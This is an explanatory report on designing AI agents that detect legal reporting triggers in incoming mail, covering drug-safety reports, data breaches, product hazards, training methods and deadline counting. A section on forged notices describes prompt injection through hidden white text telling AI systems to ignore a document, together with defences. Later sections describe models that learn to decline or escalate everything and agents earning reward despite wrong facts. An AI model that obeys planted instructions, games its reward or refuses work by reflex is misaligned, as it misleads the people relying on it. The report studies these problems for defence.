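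Sometimes the law determines how to treat a gap. A drug company has to report serious reactions fastest when they are also "unexpected", meaning the product's official information doesn't list them. If the company can't tell whether a reaction is expected, it should treat it as unexpected. A register entry therefore needs to state, for each element, whether the agent should ask about a gap or apply a default set by law.

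The last step is **opening a record or asking a question**. A useful question names the missing fact. For example, "Did anyone outside your company view or copy the customer table, and when did you first see the access?" is more useful than "Please provide more details." Asking doesn't pause any deadline that has already started. The agent checks the whole register even after it finds a match, because one message can match several entries. The supplier's email might start deadlines for notifying the data protection authority, the customers and a cyber insurer whose policy requires prompt notice.

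### The four criteria in drug safety

Drug companies have the longest experience with a test of this kind. The international guideline dates from 2003, and a revised version took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026. The US version, FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026), came out the same month. Under both versions, a report is valid only if it meets four minimum criteria. The European text uses "must" for this requirement, while the US text uses "should" because FDA guidance isn't binding.

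| Criterion | Enough | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable patient | One detail that points to a particular person, such as age, sex, initials or "elderly" | "A few patients experienced" a reaction |
| An identifiable reporter | A name, email address, town or profession; the reporter can ask to remain anonymous if the company knows that a real person exists | A social media username alone |
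| A suspected drug | At least one | For a published article, a drug that the company can show is not its own |
| A suspected reaction | Any unwelcome medical event in an unprompted report, whether or not the writer links it to the drug | An outcome alone, such as "he died", unless local rules require a report |

One sentence can meet all four criteria, even in a message sent to ask about a drug's price. If a man writes from his own email address that his mother fainted in front of him an hour after taking a tablet he names, his message identifies a patient (his mother), a reporter (the man), a drug (the tablet) and a reaction (fainting).

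The criteria suit an agent because they require little judgement. The agent doesn't have to decide how ill the patient was or whether the drug caused the reaction. Kim and colleagues found that language models were consistently better at identifying drugs and reactions in text than at working out whether one had caused the other, and for unprompted reports the rules require only the identification. The company considers seriousness afterwards, when it decides how fast to report. A reaction is serious if, for example, it causes death, a hospital stay or lasting disability, and a report that is both serious and unexpected is due within 15 calendar days. A report of a mild rash can meet all four criteria and still be handled more slowly.

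The channel through which a message arrives also matters. Many drug companies run patient support programmes, in which nurses or call-centre staff help enrolled patients to take a medicine. A reaction that comes up there counts as "solicited", and the company reports it only if the reporter or the company thinks it at least reasonably possible that the drug caused it. The same message sent to the general inbox needs no such assessment. An agent that discards the name of the channel when it extracts the facts can't tell whether the assessment is needed.

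A drug company must check for reports of adverse reactions on the websites, apps and chat rooms that it owns or controls, and on those that someone else runs for it. It has no general duty to search other people's platforms. But if an employee visits a forum for work and happens to see a report of a reaction, the company is expected to review it. An agent that reads forums all day for the marketing department would presumably come across far more of these reports than any employee, so the company should decide how to handle them before it deploys the agent.

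If one of the four criteria is missing, the case isn't yet a valid report, but the company can't drop it. It must make a diligent attempt to get the missing fact by asking specific questions, and document every attempt. It must follow up serious and unexpected cases first. In effect, the guideline requires the "missing" branch of the procedure.

### How well language models find adverse events

The most relevant evidence would come from messages that patients send to drug companies, but there is very little of it. IQVIA's *Omnichannel PSP monitoring for safety events* (2025) comes closest. IQVIA, which sells drug safety services, monitored a large drug company's patient support programme from December 2024 to September 2025, covering contacts that included calls, chats and text messages. It identified 459 events that the programme's staff hadn't reported. This suggests that staff who talk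 to patients as part of their job fail to report many events, though the count is the vendor's own and doesn't show how many events the monitoring missed or how many false alarms it raised.

Public posts have produced better measurements. Desai, Tiyyala and colleagues (2025), in *Waldo*, took 10,000 Reddit posts about delta-8-THC, a cannabis product, in which human readers had found 335 possible adverse events. The researchers measured *recall*, the share of true events that a system flags, and *precision*, the share of its flags that are right. (Medical papers often call these sensitivity and positive predictive value.)

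The researchers trained a small language model on the posts, and it reached a recall of 96.4% and a precision of 93.6%, missing 12 of the 335 events and raising 22 false alarms. The paper describes no separate test set, so the model may have been tested partly on posts it was trained on. When the researchers ran it on 437,132 posts from other forums, it flagged 28,832. They checked a random 250 of these and confirmed 86%, which is probably a fairer estimate of its precision, but they did not measure its recall on those forums.

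Two other systems did much worse on the original posts. One that relied on the frequency of words and short phrases missed 293 of the 335 events, which suggests that keywords alone are not enough. GPT-3.5, given the same written instructions as the human readers, had a recall of 51.3% and a precision of 30.0%. An agent running on a current model should do much better than this 2023 model.

The largest group of studies uses notes that doctors and nurses write about their patients. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* (Zitu, Owen and colleagues, 2025) describes irAE-GPT, which used GPT-4o without training examples to find immune reactions to cancer drugs in notes from three groups of patients. Recall ranged from 74% to 88%, and the system tended to report reactions that weren't there. *AI finds drug safety signals in clinical notes* (VUMC News, 2026), which appears to cover the published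 version of this work, explains that a general model is attractive because earlier software had to be tuned to one drug at one hospital.

In their review *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, Zitu, Manne and colleagues (2025) report a comparison with hospitals' diagnosis codes in which a language model found about 95% of true events, but only about 15% of its flags were right. These events are so rare that even a small rate of false alarms produces far more false flags than true ones. The review recommends treating the output as a cue for a pharmacist to check, and a company should probably treat its agent's flags the same way.

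These results don't transfer neatly to a company's inbox. A clinical note is about the patient's health and is written by a professional in medical vocabulary. A message to a company is usually about something else and may mention the reaction in half a sentence of everyday language. Reddit posts are closer in style, but the users are talking to each other, so there is no order number and often no way to ask a follow-up question. The company's agent has an easier job in that respect. Of the 83 studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed, 26 used clinical notes and 10 used social media or similar text. The two reviewers rated the evaluation design of at least 58 of the 83 as high-risk.

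### The burned table, step by step

Suppose the order went to an address in Ohio and the customer's last line reads "also it burned my table, so no replacement please". The agent collects the email and uses the order number to find the charger's model and delivery date. It extracts the event, keeping the word "burned". The customer hasn't said when it happened or whether anyone was hurt.

The agent then reaches the register's entry for hazardous consumer products in the United States. The test for reporting breaks down into the following elements.

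| Element | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer product that the company made and sold in the US | Order record | Met |
| An incident that suggests a hazard (the core element) | "it burned my table" | Met |
| Information that reasonably supports the existence of a defect | Nothing about the cause; the customer may have left the charger under a cushion | Missing |
| A hazard that could be substantial | Nothing about injury or the size of the burn; earlier complaints not yet checked | Missing |

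The correct result for the third row is "missing", because the first complaint can be enough to require a report. A careless agent might return "not met" because one complaint with no known cause looks like weak evidence.

Some of the missing information is in the company's own files. The agent searches earlier complaints about the same model and finds three that mention heat or a burning smell, all closed as refunds. These could change the answer to both missing elements, though they don't prove a defect. The person named in the register should judge whether four complaints reasonably support the conclusion, and should receive all four messages with the agent's result for each element.

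Meanwhile the agent can pay the refund. It should also ask the customer to stop using the charger but keep it, and ask when the burn happened, whether anyone was hurt and what the damage looks like. The stock reply for cheap electronics, "no need to send it back, just throw it away", would lead the customer to discard the best evidence of what went wrong.

Customers don't always describe a hazard so plainly. The sources of error listed in *Detecting Adverse Drug Events in Social Media*, a review of 100 studies, include sarcasm, figurative language and events that the writer only implies. Customers' messages about chargers contain all three. A search for the word "fire" would flag "This charger is fire", which is praise, and miss "great, now I need a new table too", which is a complaint.

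The customer may also have posted a review. According to Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Modernizes with AI, Raising New Compliance Risks*, the Consumer Product Safety Commission plans to use AI to look for hazards in online reviews and social media, so the regulator could conceivably notice the pattern before the company does.

### Triggers that are easy to miss

The burned table is an example of a trigger contained in a request about something else. Many support systems assign each message one category and process it only under that category, so once this email is classed as a "refund", no later step deals with fire. The remedy is to run the register check on the whole message, separately from the sorting and before the agent replies, so that the message can be treated as both a refund request and a safety complaint.

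**Facts can also be spread over several messages.** A patient might describe a reaction on Monday and name the drug on Thursday. Neither message alone meets the four criteria, so an agent that judges each email separately would miss the valid report. The procedure therefore adds related facts from the company's files and keeps partial matches open. Later messages can also change a case the company has already handled. If a patient with a mild reaction writes again from hospital, a report that was in the slow queue may now be due within 15 days of the new message.

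An agent that links related messages may wrongly merge separate incidents. A doctor and a patient may both report the same reaction, and the company should recognise the duplicate. But if the agent merges similar complaints from two customers about the same charger model, the company will count three burned tables instead of four. It is safer for the agent to link the records and let a person decide whether to merge them.

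**A third party may pass the trigger on.** For example, a retailer may forward a complaint, a lawyer may write for an injured client, or a neighbour may mention what happened next door. In the Reddit study, second-hand stories were one of the main causes of false alarms, because the researchers wanted only events that the posters had experienced themselves. A drug company can't simply dismiss such stories. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, a second-hand report is incomplete, and the company should try, where it can, to establish that there is a real patient and a real reporter.

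Forwarded messages have at least two dates. If a contractor who handles calls for a drug company received a report on 1 December and forwarded it on the 4th, the deadline runs from the 1st, because the contractor counts as the company's personnel. An agent that reads only the date at the top of the email would start counting three days late. The contractor's agreement should set a short limit for passing reports on, since the drug company remains responsible for meeting the deadline.

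**Closed tickets** are the other common place where these messages get missed. A customer replies "thanks, and by the way my hand is still blistered" to a ticket that the agent closed last week, and the software files the reply under the closed ticket. Every incoming item should go through the check, whatever the status of its ticket. The agent also shouldn't be able to close a ticket while any register entry is still open on it. When the company adds an entry to the register, it should run the new test on recent closed tickets too, because the entry may apply to messages that didn't matter under the old list.

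### Forged notices and instructions to the agent

The agent should take the facts from the message and the classification from the register, because the sender doesn't decide what those facts amount to in law. A supplier that describes an intrusion as "a minor technical matter, for information only" has an obvious interest in playing it down. The customer with the burned table has no such motive, but doesn't know that the Consumer Product Safety Commission exists. Likewise, if an email demands a reply within 24 hours, the agent records the demand but takes the due date from the law or the contract.

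Some senders go further and address the agent directly. A PDF might contain an instruction, in white text on a white page, for AI systems to file the document as advertising and take no action. This is *prompt injection*, which means planting text for a language model to read in the hope that the model will follow it. It can work because the model receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's message as one stream of text and doesn't reliably distinguish between them. A supplier would be tempted to do this if it wanted to be able to prove it had given notice but hoped nobody would act on it.

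The procedure offers some protection against planted instructions if the company builds it in separate stages. The model that reads the message can only fill in fixed fields and has no access to email, refunds or the register, so a planted instruction can at worst produce an odd entry in a field. A separate step compares the fields with the register, and ordinary code opens the obligation record once every element is met, whatever else the message says. Only a person can mark an entry as irrelevant or delete it.

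This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the planted text might cause the first model to leave out the one fact that matters, and the comparison still includes the sender's words in the quoted passages. A company can have a second model extract the facts independently and send disagreements to a person. It can also treat any text addressed to software as suspicious, since honest customers have little reason to hide instructions in white type.

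Because notices can be forged, the test should treat authenticity as a separate element from whether the document would start a deadline if genuine. For the court order, somebody can look up the court's telephone number independently and ask about the case number, since the number printed on a forged order would reach the forger. For a complaint about a charger, the agent can check whether the purchase order exists and whether the parcel arrived, which would expose a competitor who sent in fifty invented reports of fires.

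An agent shouldn't discard a message just because it looks fake. If a cyberattack has disabled a supplier's email, its security manager may be writing in a hurry from a personal account, with spelling mistakes. Under the drug safety rules, a username isn't enough to show that a patient or reporter exists, but the company should ask for at least one identifying detail where follow-up is feasible. An agent that doubts a message's authenticity should likewise treat the identifying detail as missing and ask for it.

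If the sender's words can never lower a message's classification, someone could still distract the company by sending hundreds of plausible breach reports to bury a real one. Grouping near-identical messages helps, as long as a person reads at least one from each group and the agent still checks every message for facts that the others lack.

Sometimes the sender's label has legal effect. Under many contracts, a notice is valid only if it is in writing, goes to a named address and identifies itself as a notice under a particular clause. The vendor's email about the price increase cites a clause number, which meets one of the requirements for a valid notice if the contract requires one. The agent still has to open the contract and check that the clause exists, that it allows a price increase, and that the vendor used the right address.

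## Training an agent to recognise these messages

A company can give its agent the trigger register as written instructions, or it can train the underlying language model on examples. No published experiment appears to have trained a model to recognise legal triggers in incoming mail. The closest studies test models on hospital incident reports, or train them to find drug reactions, ask for missing facts or pass decisions to people. Any estimate of how well training would work on a company's inbox is therefore an inference from other tasks.

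### Three ways to teach recognition

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on messages paired with correct answers. Reinforcement learning lets the model act, scores the result, and makes high-scoring actions more likely.

| Method | What it needs | What it changes in the model | When the law changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions plus a trigger register | A complete register and a capable model | Nothing; the model reads the relevant entries along with each message | Somebody edits one entry and the new test applies at once; if nobody does, the agent keeps applying the old law |
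| Supervised fine-tuning | Hundreds or thousands of correctly labelled messages | Its weights, the numbers that determine its answers | The old rule stays in the weights until somebody relabels messages and retrains the model |
| Reinforcement learning in a simulated inbox | Simulated mail and tools, and a program that scores what the agent does | Its weights, including habits such as when to ask | The scoring program rewards the old behaviour until somebody rewrites it and retrains the model |

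A strong model can follow instructions well when it has every relevant fact. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models Minnesota's list of 29 events that hospitals must report and asked which of 5,074 synthetic incidents were reportable. GPT-5.5 was right about 97.8% of the complete reports, but only 66.5% of the cases where the policy itself was ambiguous and the correct answer was to say so. The older GPT-5 scored 97.0% and 7.8%. Each text was entirely an incident report, so the models never had to notice an injury mentioned in a message about a refund.

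Labelled examples can also improve the instructions without any change to the model. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a system that runs a basic policy prompt over labelled cases, counts the misses and false alarms under each section, and adds rules to reduce them. If the charger company's agent kept missing complaints about heat, the system might add a line to the hazard entry saying that a burning smell counts as an incident. Lawyers can also make such changes by hand. In an example from *PolicyGuard* (2026), a contract-review question was whether information had to be marked confidential "at the time of disclosure", and that phrase could make the model overlook marking requirements. Reviewers reworded the question and changed nothing else in the system.

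The register has to be complete, though, and searching the statutes for reporting duties is not enough. The criteria in *EURO-5K* (2026), a benchmark for finding such duties in EU legislation, select sentences that require somebody to submit information to a regulatory authority. A register built only on those criteria would omit the former customer's request and the vendor's price notice, since neither involves a regulator.

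Fine-tuning can make a small, cheap model good at a narrow task, as it did for the Reddit classifier that Desai and colleagues built. Its weakness is that it stores the law in the model's weights, where nobody can edit it. *LLM Agents in Law*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists fixed weights among the obstacles to keeping up with changing regulations. If the EU does raise the GDPR's reporting threshold, a model trained on "report" and "don't report" answers will keep flagging moderate-risk breaches, which wastes some time. A new duty is more dangerous, because every old message that would have triggered it is labelled "routine", which teaches the model to ignore such messages.

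Specialist training may also make a model less likely to ask for missing information. Han and colleagues tested three medical models on cases where a decisive fact was missing, and each asked no questions in at least 98.8% of them. Llama-3.1-8B, the general model underlying the smallest of the three, failed to ask in only 13.7% of the cases, although its questions were poorly aimed. Han and colleagues suspect that medical training favours confident answers in a single turn.

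Reinforcement learning suits the parts of the job that take several steps, such as opening an attachment, finding the contract and keeping a ticket open. Getting an agent to notice that hours have passed is a separate training problem. Some of the tools for this training already exist, but none of the three projects described here rewarded an agent for noticing a legal duty. *Agent-World* (2026) includes a simulated mailbox of 2,000 invented emails, but labels them only as spam or not spam. *ToolBrain* (2025) trained models to answer questions by searching the archive of the collapsed energy company Enron. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), practice in a simulated office raised scores from about 57.8 to 64.7 on tasks involving two applications, and from 27.3 to 34.5 on those involving three.

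A company that trains its own model should train it to extract facts from messages such as "it burned my table" and compare them with whatever register entry it sees. The law should stay in the register, because thresholds and time limits change while the meaning of such messages doesn't. Some training examples can include an entry with a deliberately altered test, with the correct answer based on that test. A model that answers from memory will get these examples wrong.

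### Where the training messages come from

The best examples are real messages labelled by the people who would have to meet the duty, such as the privacy officer for data breaches and the product safety manager for burned tables. They should mark each element of the register's test as "met", "not met" or "missing" and highlight the words that justify the mark. If the test changes, software can work out the new verdict from the old marks, and people need to reread the messages only for new elements.

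Two people should label each message independently. Desai and colleagues' data was labelled this way, and the lead researcher helped to settle disagreements. Labelling is slow because triggers are rare. Desai and colleagues cite a team of safety reviewers who had to read for a median of 69 minutes to find each valid report. For *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (2025), clinical experts rated the severity of 7,094 radiation oncology reports from one institution and 571 from an outside database. The outside reports let the researchers check whether a model had learned only one institution's way of writing. A company that has several brands or operates in several countries could run the same kind of check.

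**Synthetic messages** can cover triggers that a company seldom sees, such as a court order by email. Han and colleagues' method for generating hospital incident reports would adapt well to this. They began with a "clause card", which breaks one part of the policy into the conditions that decide the verdict, the facts that satisfy each condition, and the correct verdict. A language model invented facts to fit the card, and an automated check compared them with the conditions. The model then wrote up the incident in the style and setting of a real Japanese hospital report. The system extracted the facts from the finished text and discarded the case if they no longer matched. Two patient safety experts reviewed 90 of the results and agreed with the card's verdict on 87.

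A register entry could serve as the card, and old tickets could supply the style. Invented complaints tend to be tidier than real ones, a limitation that Han and colleagues acknowledge in their own reports. Some training examples should therefore mention the fire only after the order number and a complaint about delivery. If every court order in the training set is synthetic and every routine message is real, the model can score perfectly just by recognising synthetic prose, so the company should generate routine messages in the same way.

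**Matched pairs** prevent that shortcut and several others. The two messages in a pair differ in only one legal element, so the model can't separate them by length, tone or vocabulary.

| Element that differs | Starts the deadline | Does not start it |
|---|---|---|
| The data are personal (GDPR breach report) | "On Thursday night someone outside our company downloaded the customer table from the shared database." | "On Thursday night someone outside our company downloaded the stock table from the shared database." |
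| The sender wants their own data (GDPR access request) | "what do you have on me?" | "what do you have for me?" |

The stock table in the first pair is assumed to contain no names. The second message in that pair is as alarming as the first and might start a deadline under the supplier's contract, so the label must apply to one register entry, not to the whole message. The messages in the second pair differ by one preposition, but one is a statutory request and the other is probably from a customer hoping for a discount.

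A third version leaves out a fact. If the supplier writes only that someone downloaded "a table", personal data should be marked "missing", and the agent should ask which table. The set also needs pairs of messages that differ in tone but have the same legal effect, such as a furious and a cheerful account of the same burn, with the same label on both.

### Why past tickets are biased labels

A company with years of closed tickets can't reliably use its staff's past escalations in place of labelling, because staff filed the triggers they missed as routine. For example, the three earlier complaints about heat from the same charger were all closed as refunds, so an agent trained on those tickets would learn that heat doesn't matter.

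Suppose that 10,000 tickets contain 100 true triggers and that staff caught 60. The other 40 are mislabelled. They make up only 0.4% of the tickets, but they are concentrated among the understated messages, where the company most needs help. Staff catch the customer who writes "FIRE" in the subject line but miss the one who mentions a scorch mark while asking for a refund, so nearly every trigger in an understated message has the wrong label.

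Checking the model against the same staff-labelled tickets hides the messages that staff missed. If staff flagged only 60 of 100 relevant messages, a model that copied them exactly would appear to have a recall of 100%, when its true recall was 60%. A better model that found all 100 would appear to raise 40 false alarms, and somebody would probably tune it until it stopped flagging those 40 messages.

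The people responsible for each duty should reread a random sample of tickets labelled "routine", plus a larger sample from the places where triggers are often missed, such as refund requests and replies to closed tickets. They should see only the information available on the day the message arrived, because a reader who knows that a house later burned down is likely to see warnings in harmless messages. The company can also work backwards from known incidents, such as a recall or an insurance claim, to the first message that mentioned the problem. Until someone has reread a ticket, it is safer to treat it as unlabelled than as an example of a harmless message.

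### Weighting misses more heavily than false alarms

Even with correct labels, ordinary training gives too little attention to rare triggers. The word-frequency model that Desai and colleagues tried was right about 97% of posts, although it missed most of the adverse events, because nearly all the posts contained none. One correction is to make a miss cost more during training:

L = −[w·y·log p + (1−y)·log(1−p)]

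Here L is the loss for one message, the penalty that training tries to reduce on average. The label y is 1 if the message is a true trigger and 0 if it isn't. The model's output p lies between 0 and 1, with higher values favouring "trigger". The logarithm is natural. The weight w is the ratio of the loss for a miss to the loss for an equally confident false alarm, and w = 1 gives the ordinary loss.

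If the model assigns p = 0.1 to a message that starts a deadline, the loss is 2.3 when w = 1 and 23 when w = 10. If it assigns p = 0.9 to a routine message, the loss is 2.3 for either value of w.

Suppose an inbox holds 10,000 messages, and the model can sort them into only four kinds and can't tell apart the messages within a kind. If a share q of one kind are triggers, the average loss for that kind is lowest when p = wq / (wq + 1 − q). The agent flags a message when p is above 0.5.

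| Kind of message | Messages | True triggers | p when w = 1 | p when w = 10 | p when w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report of fire or injury | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.99 | Over 0.99 |
| Heat, smell or scorch mark | 200 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Vague fault | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Everything else | 8,760 | 4 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | 0.04 |
| **Misses** | | | 64 | 24 | 4 |
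| **False alarms** | | | 4 | 164 | 1,144 |

Raising w from 1 to 10 catches 40 more triggers but adds 160 false alarms, or four per extra trigger. Raising it from 10 to 100 catches another 20, with 49 more false alarms for each. That may still be worthwhile for injuries but hardly ever for a vendor's price notice, so each register entry should have its own weight. Changing the weight doesn't make the model any better at telling messages apart, which requires better examples or a better model.

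The weight also means that p is no longer the probability that a message is a trigger. When w is 10, the model gives 0.71 to a message that has a 20% chance of being a trigger. The company has to allow for this when setting the escalation threshold, or it will count the harm of a miss twice. Padding the training set with synthetic triggers has much the same effect. If triggers are 1% of the inbox but half of the training set, the padding acts like a weight of 99, and with a w of 10 as well, the combined weight is 990.

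### Experiments on asking and escalating

Several recent experiments have trained models to pass a decision to a person or ask for a missing fact, but none involved a legal deadline. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had models predict outcomes, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then either act on the prediction or escalate the decision to a person. The prompt stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. When a mistake cost four times as much as a person's time, Qwen3.5-9B made the cheaper choice 62.0% of the time with an ordinary prompt. Stating the costs and letting the model reason at length raised that to 78.8%.

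The researchers then fine-tuned the model on worked examples that took the accuracy figure from the prompt and calculated the expected cost of acting. It then made almost no mistakes, even on a film-recommendation task it hadn't trained on. But when they removed the accuracy figure, the model invented one, usually between 75% and 85%. Its score fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% at the four-to-one cost ratio. Messages to a company don't come with an accuracy figure, so a company that copied this training would have to measure its agent's error rate for each register entry and include it in the prompt. Alternatively, a second model could estimate when the first is wrong, as *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes for content moderation.

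The training method greatly affects how well an agent handles missing facts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, measured how often a small model asked when a request was incomplete and went ahead when it was complete. The untrained model was right 65.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final outcome left it at 66.1%, and fine-tuning on demonstrations raised it to 77.5%. The paper's own method reached 84.0%. It continues a conversation several times from the same point, with and without a particular question, and credits the question with the difference in results. An agent trained this way should learn not to ask the customer for irrelevant details such as the charger's colour. All the users were simulated, and the method needs to replay the same conversation many times, which is impossible with real customers.

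In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) built 25,000 synthetic dialogues and had a language model grade each clarifying question. Success on booking tasks rose from 25.6% to 46.2%.

Telling an agent to ask more questions is of limited use. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid parts of simulated customers' replies from an agent. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the agent ask five times as often after a gap, but its success rate changed by less than two percentage points. The agent was poor at recognising what it lacked, and marked as missing about half of the details it had already received. Results improved when the agent wrote down before each action what the task needed, what was missing and how it was filling the gap, and training used those notes to compare attempts that had reached the same situation. With incomplete replies,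 this raised the smaller model's success rate to 76.8%, from 72.0% under standard reinforcement learning. Rewarding the notes for accuracy had not helped in earlier experiments. The notes resemble the register's "met" and "missing" marks, so the result is mildly encouraging for the procedure, though the tasks were restaurant and train bookings rather than messages that start deadlines.

Rewarding caution can also make a model too cautious. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses how a model that loses points for errors can end up declining every question. As it answers less, it learns less about whether its answers would have been right, so nothing corrects the behaviour. The equivalent in an inbox would be an agent that escalates every message. Training can also have the opposite effect. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) cites work in which reinforcement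 learning reduced a model's willingness to say that it couldn't tell.

Mixed training data should help against both. About 40% of the examples in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) were answerable, so a model that always declined would have scored badly. When a model declines to answer, *Abstain-R1* (2026) requires it to name the missing information or ask a question that would obtain it. A company could likewise give no credit for an escalation that doesn't say which element is unsettled.

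### Formally verified law as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a marker to grade answers, and a model that learns to please a human or AI marker may not be learning the law. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes a marker that persuasive answers can't sway. A language model translates a statute, including its general rules and exceptions, into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language designed for legislation. A small separate program, the kernel, then checks the translation.

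The kernel verifies that each operation applies to the right type of value, which rules out adding a date to a sum of money. It also checks that every input produces a result and that no two exceptions conflict. It then tests constraints that the law should always satisfy, for example that a deadline never falls before its trigger. A solver searches for any input that would break each constraint. If it proves that there is none, the constraint holds in every case.

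The model earns full marks if its program passes both the first of these checks and a set of tests drawn from legal commentary and worked examples. It earns partial credit if the program passes only the check, and nothing if the program fails the check. It also earns smaller rewards for following the statute's structure and for writing code that still matches the statute when translated back into prose. The model writes several versions of each provision, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Legal experts correct the provisions that the model gets right only some of the time, and their corrections become new tests.

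Heydari and Leowald report no training results and say they haven't benchmarked the system. They rely on the success of similar methods in mathematics and on early work with legal code. In one of those studies, GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala code that was syntactically valid 88.8% of the time, but valid syntax doesn't establish that the code represented the law correctly.

Heydari and Leowald call the kernel a "perfect reward signal", which is too generous. For the German rules on counting periods, they name two constraints, that the deadline can't precede the trigger and that moving it to a working day can't make it earlier. A program that allowed 96 hours for a GDPR breach report, instead of the correct 72, would satisfy both. Only a test containing the correct deadline would catch the mistake, and a person has to write that test. Heydari and Leowald accept that the code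 may encode the wrong rule, but argue that existing legal AI has the same problem along with several others.

The reward has a more basic limit when applied to an inbox. It trains a model to translate statutes, and even if a company extended it to an agent's conclusions, the kernel would check only the deduction, without access to the message. It could prove that a report is due if an intruder has obtained personal data and the company is aware of it, but not whether "unusual access" means that an intruder has obtained any. If the agent read the email about the burned table and recorded "no damage", the kernel would correctly deduce from that record that no duty arose, and the agent would receive the full reward despite its mistake. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) has a similar gap. Its six auxiliary rewards check such things as whether a cited statute exists and whether the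 conclusion is consistent with it, but none compares the model's facts with the source document.

Synthetic messages could provide the missing check, because whoever generates them knows which facts were included and which were deliberately left out. Part of an agent's reward could depend on identifying both, and the rest on reaching a conclusion that the verified rule supports. Nobody appears to have tried this yet.

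## Calculating the due date

To fill in the due date on an obligation record, an agent has to choose the start event and then count from it. Choosing the start event means reading the message, the law and sometimes a contract. Ordinary code can do the counting exactly if it is given the applicable counting rule, but these rules differ more than most people expect.

### A 72-hour period that starts on a Friday

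Suppose that at 17:20 on the same Friday, 4 December 2026, the charger company's supplier follows up its email about "unusual access" and confirms that an outsider has downloaded the customer table. The company is now aware of a breach, so it has 72 hours to notify the authority.

The counting rules are in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971), which applies to EU legislation unless that legislation provides otherwise. The count excludes the hour in which the event happens. The company became aware between 17:00 and 18:00 on Friday, so the first hour that counts begins at 18:00. The 24th hour ends at 18:00 on Saturday and the 72nd at 18:00 on Monday 7 December. Code that added 72 hours to the timestamp would give 17:20 on Monday, which is early but harmless.

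The weekend doesn't extend the company's deadline. Under the regulation, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays count unless a rule excludes them. A deadline that falls on one of those days moves to the next working day, unless the period is set in hours. If the company had become aware at 17:20 on Thursday 24 December, its 72 hours would have ended at 18:00 on Sunday 27 December.

Article 3(5) requires any period of two days or more to include at least two working days. The paragraph on weekends expressly excludes periods in hours and this one doesn't, so a company could argue that 72 hours is a period of three days. It would also have to argue that parts of working days don't count, because the 72 hours already include parts of two, Friday and Monday. If both arguments succeeded, the company would have until the end of Tuesday. A regulator could answer that a rule about days doesn't apply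 to periods in hours. Code can calculate both deadlines, but a lawyer has to choose between them, and the agent should use 18:00 on Monday until the lawyer does.

### Days, working days and months

The table applies the same regulation to other periods that start with an event at 17:20 on Friday 4 December 2026.

| Period | Ends | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Monday 7 December, 18:00 | The weekend counts |
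| 3 days | End of Tuesday 8 December | Saturday to Monday includes only one working day, so the period extends to a second |
| 3 working days | End of Wednesday 9 December | The weekend doesn't count |
| 15 days | End of Monday 21 December | The 15th day is a Saturday |
| 1 month | End of Monday 4 January 2027 | Same date in the following month |

Here, 72 hours and three days end 30 hours apart, although they are the same length. The trigger register should therefore store each period in the unit the law uses, and the code should never convert between units.

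The **public holidays** that count under the regulation are those of the member state where the company has to act. Tuesday 8 December is a holiday in Italy and Austria, so in those countries the three days would end on Wednesday and the three working days on Thursday.

Under the regulation, a period in months ends on the same date of the final month as "the day which initiates the period". The former customer's request for data arrived on 4 December, but the first day that counts is the 5th, and the phrase could mean either day. The agent should record the earlier due date, 4 January. If the final month has no such date, the period ends on that month's last day, so the response to a request that arrives on 31 March is due on 30 April.

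The regulation doesn't govern the 30 days in the vendor's contract. The 30th day is Sunday 3 January, or Saturday 2 January if the day of receipt counts. The contract and the national law that governs it determine whether the deadline moves to Monday. Friday is New Year's Day, so a cautious company would object by Thursday 31 December.

**Time zones** matter most for periods in days. A message that reaches a server at 23:30 on Friday in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) arrives at 00:30 on Saturday, Paris time, which can move the deadline by a day. The agent should store the time of arrival with its time zone and convert it to local time before counting.

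Deadlines set in hours can be miscalculated when the clocks change. European clocks went back an hour on Sunday 25 October 2026. A 72-hour period that began at 18:00 on the Friday before ended at 17:00 on Monday, because Sunday had 25 hours. Software that added three calendar days would have given 18:00, an hour too late.

### A tribunal limit with a pause

Some periods can pause partway through and then resume, such as the time limit for claiming unfair dismissal in Britain. A law firm or trade union may receive an email from someone who has just lost their job and wants to make such a claim. According to *Employment tribunal time limits*, guidance from the public conciliation service Acas, the limit for most claims has been three months minus one day. The statute counts three months "beginning with" the last day of employment, so that day counts, unlike the first day under the EU regulation.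 In Acas's example, a worker whose employer underpaid them on 1 May has until 11:59pm on 31 July.

The worker must contact Acas before claiming, and Acas then offers to conciliate. Section 207B of the Employment Rights Act 1996, *Extension of time limits to facilitate conciliation before institution of proceedings*, sets the rules for pausing the time limit. Day A is the day the worker contacts Acas, and Day B is the day they receive a certificate that conciliation is over. The days after Day A, up to and including Day B, don't count towards the limit. If the limit would still expire between Day A and one month after Day B, it moves to one month after Day B.

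Employment Cases Update's *Luton Borough Council v Haque UKEATPA/0260/17/JOJ* gives the dates of a real case.

1. Mr Haque's employment ended on 20 June 2016. Three months later is 20 September, and one day less is 19 September.
2. Day A was 22 July and Day B was 22 August. From 23 July to 22 August is 31 days.
3. Adding 31 days to 19 September gives 20 October.
4. One month after Day B is 22 September. The limit of 20 October is already later than that, so the one-month rule adds nothing.

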